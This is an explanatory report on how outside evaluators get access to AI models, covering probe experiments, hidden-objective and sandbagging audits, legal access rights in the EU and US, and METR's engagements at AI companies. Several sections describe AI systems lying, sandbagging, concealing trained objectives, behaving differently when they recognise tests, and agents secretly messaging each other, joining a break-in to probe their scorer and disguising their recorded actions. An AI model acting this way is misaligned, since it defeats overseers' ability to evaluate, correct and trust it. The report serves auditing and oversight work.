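The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes on artificial data, and gave each probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. On a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the model's internals by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because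 a fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. The result supports O'Neil's position on the type of audit she describes.

But her method depends on the company handing over genuine records. The second task was to detect a developer that cheats by answering an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. To make the cheating subtle, Goyal and colleagues looked for the input most similar to each query that would get the opposite prediction with about the same confidence, then substituted the model's response to that input.

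They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A probe gives each answer a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.50 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every manipulated answer scores higher than every honest one.

With access only to the model's predictions, the probes stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how many queries or how much computing power they had, because a "yes" that belongs to another applicant looks exactly like any other "yes". On average, access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, and the last hidden layer, the one nearest the output, added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, while the first layer added 0.05, presumably because it preserves details of the input that later layers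 have lost. With access beyond the predictions, more queries helped up to about 100 per model.

A cryptographic proof like FlashProve's would also expose a substituted response without showing the auditor any activations, so verification could replace access in some cases.

The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probes' input included the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

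| Average AUROC for lie detection | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer did slightly better than a probe with 30 times as many transcripts and no hidden layers. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. But the pattern varied between models, which makes it harder to justify a developer and an auditor settling on that one layer. With the reply text alone, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma. Mistral's model was also the only one where deeper layers kept helping, and where extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. A rule based on tests of one model might therefore require too little access to another.

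Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on three kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. A model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions, chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, or contradicted its own established description of itself. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the second kind of lie, the probes scored 0.49 and 0.47 for two of the models, no better than chance. More transcripts usually made the results slightly worse, as did more access for some kinds of lies. The probes had probably learned signs specific to their training examples, perhaps including traces of the instruction to lie. Auditors won't usually know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably a better guide to real audits than 0.98.

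Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can flag mostly honest answers when lies are rare. It might catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest answers. If 100 of 100,000 answers are lies, it would flag 90 lies and 4,995 honest answers, so about 98% of the flagged answers would be honest. An auditor could use it to decide which transcripts to read first, but not to support an accusation against a developer.

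These audits were also small and simulated. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs each, and the probes learned from more than 1,000 similar classifiers for which the right answer was known. Nobody has 1,000 frontier models labeled as honest or manipulated. The charts that compare combinations of resources show the best of 64 runs on the test data, while a real auditor might get only one. Other methods could do better than the probes with the same resources. None of the tasks gave the auditor weights, training data or the ability to choose each query based on the last answer. The exact figures are therefore a poor basis for regulation, but there is good reason to expect the broad pattern to hold. An auditor who counts outcomes needs many of them, and an auditor trying to catch a substituted answer needs access to something that the substitution changes.

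### Searching for a hidden objective

In another experiment, in 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and had teams of people search for it. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes how they trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's outputs during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. The model's objective was to exploit these supposed preferences, for example by adding chocolate to recipes whether or not users wanted it. The researchers then trained the model to conceal what it had learned.

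Four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only public API access. Goyal and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that access matters.

It is less clear which kind of access mattered, because only one team failed and it lacked both the weights and the training data. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the successes relied on the training data. That data included documents describing the false beliefs, so a team could find the answer by searching it well. A real developer's data is vastly larger, and an objective that emerged by accident might not be written down anywhere. The experiment is good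 evidence for giving evaluators training data and weaker evidence for giving them weights.

A later method, *Diff Mining*, needs neither. It compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. On Spanish text, the tokens whose scores rose most included color names, which matched the false belief that reward models favor color words in Spanish answers. The token "AI" also ranked high, which pointed to the common theme. An evaluator could use this method with grey-box access if the developer also supplied the earlier version of the model.

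Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the search on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. Using only ordinary chat, the agent guessed correctly at least once in 35.5% of attempts.

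The best tools were black-box. In one, a second AI wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the chat format. These continuations sometimes revealed things the model didn't disclose when answering as an assistant, and the tool raised the success rate to 58%. White-box tools did worse. On models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they did slightly worse than chat alone. One tool, which altered activations to make the models more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

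These results suggest that deeper access does not always help an investigator find more, but they partly reflect the limits of the agent doing the investigating. The agent often failed to use a tool, or saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One white-box tool detected activity related to the format of programming contests, a strong hint that the model was cheating on programming tests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. Much stronger agents now exist and might do better. On the hardest group of models, though, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

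The "black-box" tools also required more access than an ordinary user has. A chat window doesn't let users make a model continue raw text or force it to begin its answer with chosen words. A developer that gave evaluators only the public product would prevent them from using the tools that worked best.

A model that hides an ability may be even harder to catch than one that hides an objective. Evaluators call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and it could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a contest in which one team prepared five models and another had to identify which were sandbagging. Two of the models underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but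 had odd behaviours meant to attract suspicion.

After 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and measurements of activations, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Black-box methods failed because the first team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. A probe for deception in the activations correctly flagged one sandbagger, but harmless habits such as double negatives also triggered it.

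The second team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. But an evaluator with fine-tuning access who wants to know how dangerous a model could be could still measure the restored ability without having to decide whether the model had been hiding it. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that deliberately underperform without having been trained to.

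### Models that recognize tests

Black-box testing relies on models behaving in tests as they would in use. This assumption is becoming weaker because models increasingly recognize tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the research institute AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume that test recognition affects every black-box result. Apollo specializes in testing models for deception, where the problem is worst because a deceptive model that recognizes a test has a reason to behave well until the test ends.

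Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. An evaluator who can read the reasoning can spot these remarks, and one who can also edit it can measure how they affect the model's behavior. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research removed such remarks from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, and the rate at which o3 took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When the researchers inserted such remarks instead, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who did not account for this effect would have underestimated how often o3 takes covert actions.

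A model may also recognize a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic examined activations in its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken test awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. An evaluator with access only to the written reasoning would have missed most of this awareness. When Anthropic suppressed activity associated with test recognition in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehavior increased somewhat.

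The 6.5% figure is less certain than the results for o3, because it depends on methods that interpret activations, and nobody has an independent record of what the model recognized. The lie detectors that failed on new kinds of lies and the deception probe that reacted to double negatives show how such methods can go wrong. Suppressing a signal and observing the model's behavior is a more direct test, but it can distort the model in other ways, as the false confessions in *AuditBench* show. To check for this, an evaluator would need access to the activations to repeat the experiment with unrelated changes of the same size and see whether they had a similar effect.

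Apollo Research asks that outside evaluators get, at a minimum, the model's unedited reasoning, permission to fine-tune, versions with fewer safeguards, relevant tools and intermediate activations. This list includes parts of all three Access Levels. If a developer can suppress its model's awareness of tests, outsiders should be able to do the same. Apollo would benefit commercially from such access, but its argument is based mainly on experiments that black-box evaluators couldn't have run.

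It also proposes parity: if a developer's own evaluators relied on some form of access, outside evaluators should get an equivalent, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Regulators would not have to decide which numbers inside a model matter for each test, and the requirement would keep up as methods improve. But a company that never examined its model's activations would not have to let anyone else examine them, so parity would need to be combined with a minimum standard of access.

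## Legal rights of access and required audits

Evaluators can list the access they need, as Apollo Research has, but a developer can refuse unless a law gives evaluators a right to it. Laws that grant this right differ in who may examine the evidence, what they may see, who decides when the company objects, and what happens if the company refuses.

| Rule | Who may examine | What they may see | Who decides on objections | Cost of refusing |
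|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | The European Commission | Documents and information | The Commission, then the EU's courts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission's AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints | The model, potentially including its weights | The Commission, then the EU's courts | The same |
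| US framework under the June 2026 executive order | Federal agencies | Models before release | No published procedure | None stated |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers | Data held by very large platforms and search engines | A national regulator | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An auditor hired by the employer or the tool's vendor | Whatever data the auditor can obtain | No procedure | $500 to $1,500 per violation |

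### The European Commission's powers

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to check their compliance. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to make such a request. The developer must reply, and remains responsible for an incomplete or misleading answer even if its lawyers supplied it.

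Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model directly when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and can request access to the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, leaves developers less room for long arguments about what is "appropriate" because it lists what access may include. The list covers the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs, which would allow experiments like the ones in which Anthropic suppressed its models' awareness of tests. Access may also include everything the developer's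 employees have, which is close to the parity that Apollo Research wants. Where necessary to protect the evaluation, the Commission can make the developer turn off any logging of the evaluators' work, since the logs could reveal the test questions.

A developer can give reasons for doubting the experts' independence or competence, but the Commission decides whether to keep them. When it judges independence, the Commission must consider any contract an expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Applying this strictly might exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, since they learned by working with the developers.

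The two articles cover documents, information and the model. Neither mentions entering a developer's offices or interviewing its staff, although the Commission has both powers over large platforms under the Digital Services Act.

Under the AI Act, a developer that refuses access to a model faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and there is a risk of serious damage.

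The Commission has so far used Article 91 but apparently not Article 92. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29 and describes two sets. One set went to some of the most advanced developers and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance.

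In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about that summer's break-ins, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

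A request for information can't solve that last problem, because a developer can't disclose what it doesn't know. Someone would have to search the logs, and it isn't clear that a right to examine a "model" and its hosting infrastructure covers every log of past tests.

Both companies' answers arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, a Commission spokesperson said it had sent only requests for information. But Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could begin that month or in January.

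If they do, the companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt it covers the break-ins. A Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Article 55 supports this view because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's development. But if the specialists are right, the EU's access rights are weakest before release, when an evaluation could do the most good.

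The Commission has also obtained access by agreement. On June 1, before its powers took effect, it confirmed a deal with Anthropic to examine the Mythos model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The Commission is building secure environments to test models itself, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about these environments. Developers probably find it easier to agree when they know the Commission could soon compel them.

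### Voluntary access in the United States

The US government has no comparable right. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. A developer may ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, in consultation with other security officials. The threshold depends on a classified assessment of cyber capabilities, so a model whose only dangerous capabilities were in biology might not qualify.

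Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order as stating that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, so a developer that declines breaks no rule. What happened to Anthropic ten days later suggests that declining may still harm a developer.

Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, reportedly giving it as little as 90 minutes to comply. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. An anonymous White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them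 for hours to work with us". The department lifted the controls after 19 days, once Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so another developer can't tell what would trigger a similar order or what would end it. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass judicial accountability. A European developer that receives an Article 92 request at least learns its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and can challenge a fine in court.

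The framework is secret. According to an Axios report summarized in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), it covers closed models and exempts open-source ones, and officials test each model in a secure environment. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments have good reason to review dangerous models before release and to keep their test methods classified. But she thinks the government should publish the thresholds that trigger a review. US export rules for encryption did this by publishing key lengths, so companies knew when the rules applied to them.

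The framework may also affect other governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute has since published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so it did not lose access permanently. But it had no legal right to demand access, even though it is a government body with some of the most experienced testers in the world.

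### Researchers' rights under the Digital Services Act

The EU's AI Act does not give independent researchers a right to examine models, but Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 gives them a right to data from large online platforms. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it covers an AI model only when the model is part of such a service. It is still the most fully developed legal procedure for giving outsiders access to a technology company's evidence.

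Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video app recommends material about self-harm to teenagers. She applies to a national regulator known as a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on the application. For many of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator. The researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that she can protect the data. She must also explain why the research needs this data for this length of time, and commit to publishing the results free of charge.

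If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request on the researcher's behalf. Refusing a request from its regulator is much riskier for the platform than ignoring an email from an academic.

The platform has 15 days to object, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if providing access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. In either case it must propose an alternative, such as different data or another way of providing access. The coordinator then has another 15 days to decide. Particularly sensitive data can stay in a secure environment, where researchers run their analysis without taking a copy.

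Much of this could apply to AI developers. A similar request might cover transcripts of safety tests or a sample of deployment logs. The rule that a company must propose an alternative is especially useful, because a developer that withholds its weights on security grounds would have to suggest another way to answer the question, such as running the evaluator's code on its own servers.

The DSA's timetable would work less well for frontier AI. Researchers could not apply for non-public data until October 29, 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect, nearly three years after the DSA became law. A coordinator then has 80 working days to decide whether to request the data from the platform, and any objection from the platform adds more time. A frontier developer might release several new models in that time.

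Early enforcement concerned a simpler duty in the same article, to let researchers collect data that is already public on a platform. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made researchers go through overly burdensome procedures. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, one of which was obstructing this kind of research. X's terms of service had barred eligible researchers from collecting public posts automatically. The right therefore has some force, but even for this simpler duty, the case against X took two years from opening to fine.

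### External evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and openly but found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

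People disagree about whether the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to use external experts. Virkkunen told journalists that it does, while NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the Act only recommends it. The Act's text requires these developers to evaluate their models and carry out adversarial testing, but doesn't require outsiders to do it. For a developer that has signed the EU's code of practice, the commitment to external evaluation is part of how it shows that it complies with the Act. A developer that hasn't signed, as Meta declined to do in 2025, can try to satisfy the AI Office in some other way.

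The developer also chooses the evaluator and negotiates the terms, so the Code gives no particular evaluator a right of access. The AI Office is trying to limit that choice. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes a planned system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The AI Office has not yet settled the terms for the deepest kind of access. In its *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop, the Commission asks what embedded evaluators should be able to see and how to resolve disputes over the scope of their work.

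### American laws on audits and auditors

American legislators have taken up outside audits quickly, but only some of their laws and bills require developers to have one. Others create a license or register for auditors but make hiring them optional. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* compares the main examples.

| Law or bill | Status | Must a developer have an audit? | Who approves the auditors? |
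|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | No public body named; auditors must be competent and financially independent |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, every six months | Department of Commerce |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No | The same agency keeps a register, which auditors must join by 2029 |
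| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five organizations in a pilot |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | No | Attorney general |

Illinois SB 315 applies to large frontier developers and concerns catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would cover only very large developers and have independent verification organizations (IVOs) check that those developers are reducing catastrophic risks. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

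California's SB 813 lets an organization become a designated independent verification organization (IVO) if it demonstrates expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use one. The designation could still matter if customers or insurers begin to ask for it, and it might help a developer in Illinois choose an auditor for the state's required audit. Connecticut offers a more direct incentive, because companies that volunteer for its pilot and pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits.

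Laws that only approve auditors cannot guarantee access, because an IVO that no developer hires has nothing to examine. A required audit forces the developer to give an auditor some access, but it may be of little use if the developer can decide what the auditor sees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* quotes a description of such an audit as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". The paper lists no minimum level of access for any of the laws and bills it compares.

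The paper proposes a procedure that borrows from the DSA. Before testing, the IVO would write a plan stating its question, the system version, its methods and the evidence it needs. The public body that approves IVOs would judge whether the request was proportionate. A company that objected would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator could make a binding decision.

Auditors could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer couldn't gain by withholding evidence. If the law accepts only "pass" or "fail", an auditor who has found no fault in the material provided will be under pressure to write "pass".

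A legal right of access to one organization may also fail because another holds the evidence. The paper gives the example of Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data from its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency could not provide credible, complete and timely answers, which hampered later audits. A hospital or bank that uses a frontier model would be in a similar position, so the paper proposes that developers have a duty to share information with IVOs that audit their customers' systems.

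The White House has asked AI companies to undergo audits that no law requires. On September 29, 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump and promised, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

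These dates come a year or more before the first audits in Illinois, but the commitments are voluntary, and a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on poor terms. As an example of such terms, NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take a law specifying how extensive evaluations should be.

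### What New York City's audit law produced

Legally required audits can achieve little. New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools, since July 2023. Employers that use these tools must commission an independent audit for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, though it may face a discrimination suit under other laws.

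In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to disclose the decision. When an employer has posted nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it uses no such tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

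The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers that saw bad results may have decided that their tools fell outside the law and published nothing. A reader who sees only the published results can't tell which. The same problem arises when a developer runs five safety tests and publishes only the best one.

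Local Law 144 requires an audit but gives the auditor no power to demand evidence for it. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors that build the tools.

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was enforcing the law. The department mainly waited for complaints, and it had received only two in about two years. One reason may be that rejected candidates rarely know that a tool was involved. Another is that the city's information line misdirected 75% of the comptroller's test calls about the subject. When the department examined 32 companies on its own initiative, it identified one violation. The comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 possible violations at the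 same companies.

For anyone drafting an AI audit law, the most useful result is that the auditors found 17 potential violations where the department had found one. Both examined the same 32 companies under the same statute, so the department could have found many more without any new legal powers if it had had people who knew what to look for.

Illinois's law uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's. This avoids a mistake in New York's law, which depends on how much weight a manager gives to a score, something a developer would find easier to dispute. Illinois also has only a handful of companies to watch, but it still needs to find officials who can recognize a poor audit, and has until 2028 to do so.

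### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Some people who find faults in AI systems have no contract with the developer and no legal right of access. They open an account and test the system themselves. This may break the terms of service, which often prohibit attempts to get around safeguards, and the developer can close their accounts or sue them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbor, under which a developer would not sue people who test its system in good faith and report flaws responsibly. The second is a technical safe harbor, which would protect them from losing their accounts. The second promise matters because lawsuits are rare, while a suspension can end a study within minutes.

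One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. A developer can't easily tell a biosecurity specialist who asks about pathogens from someone who wants to make one, since both may send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, and that developers should offer a fair way to appeal suspensions. The promise not to sue is easier to keep, because a company can examine what someone did before deciding whether to sue.

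American law only partly protects these testers. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking statute for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it's unclear whether a study of racial bias or harmful advice counts as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI safety researchers from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that account rules and terms of service were the researchers' main obstacles, and that an exemption wouldn't change them.

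Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and must follow the developer's procedure for reporting flaws. The promise covers evaluators who have applied and been accepted by the developer, so a researcher who tests a chatbot without applying may have no protection.

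## Outside evaluators at work inside AI companies

In 2026, several developers let outside evaluators examine unreleased models and internal logs, and sometimes speak to staff. No law required this, so each engagement had its own terms.

METR did most of the outside evaluation work inside AI companies, sometimes with Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. Five of METR's engagements differed widely in what the evaluators could see and what they could publish.

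| Engagement | People and time | Scope | Within reach | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February and March | METR staff | Risks at four companies | Each company's most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning; non-public information | Companies approved any non-public detail |
| Hugging Face break-in, July and August | Three people; six days on site | Seven questions about what OpenAI's agents did | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files; staff who answered questions; not the main model | OpenAI could redact non-public information; the evaluators could say whether the cuts mattered |
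| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI, July 21 to August 11 | Two people; three weeks | OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own |
| Research speed at Anthropic, August to October | METR staff; about 11 weeks | How much AI accelerates Anthropic's research | Internal data and interviews with staff | METR's conclusions, without much of the evidence |
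| Embedded team at Anthropic, announced October 15 | Six people; ongoing | Risks, incidents and company practices | Internal tools and staff; not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public |

### One report on four companies

Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which came out in May 2026 and also drew on system cards, other published material and METR's own tests.

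METR assessed whole companies rather than single models about to be released. An evaluation timed to a public release misses the months when a developer uses a model only in-house. METR designed the assessment to be repeated at regular intervals. In its June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that the depth of access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. It considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of one model at release, at least for risks from misalignment, in which a model works toward aims its developer didn't intend.

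The procedure still depended on trust. METR relied on the companies to say honestly which internal model was the most capable, and checking that would probably require something like the compute accounting that Brundage and colleagues propose. A company could also, in principle, have approved reassuring details for publication and withheld awkward ones. METR could consider both kinds of details, but readers couldn't tell how much its judgment depended on unpublished evidence.

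### Six days on the Hugging Face break-in

On July 28, METR published an outline of what outsiders would need to ask, see and publish to investigate a misbehaving AI thoroughly. The next evening, two of its staff and Redwood's chief scientist arrived at OpenAI to study how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) answers seven questions within a scope that OpenAI set. The questions cover what the agents did and in what order, how they worked together, why they joined the attack and how they tampered with their own records. The scope left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also left out how OpenAI investigated the break-in and planned to prevent another, so the investigators could not judge whether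 OpenAI had responded well.

The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI invited the investigators back on August 5, after their first report raised questions about how the company had put the data together. It invited them again on August 15, with a fuller set of transcripts, after their second report noted gaps. Without the extra days, the investigators would have misunderstood who was organizing much of the agents' work. Many messages mentioned "PHASEONE", which they first took for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

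The transcripts recorded each agent's actions and unedited reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, whereas early accounts had said they were looking for the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer they had reached by cheating. An investigator with only Hugging Face's server logs would have had little chance of discovering this motive.

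Part of the evidence was false because agents had disguised some of their recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale. They showed little tendency to alter their written reasoning, so it was probably more reliable than the record of their actions.

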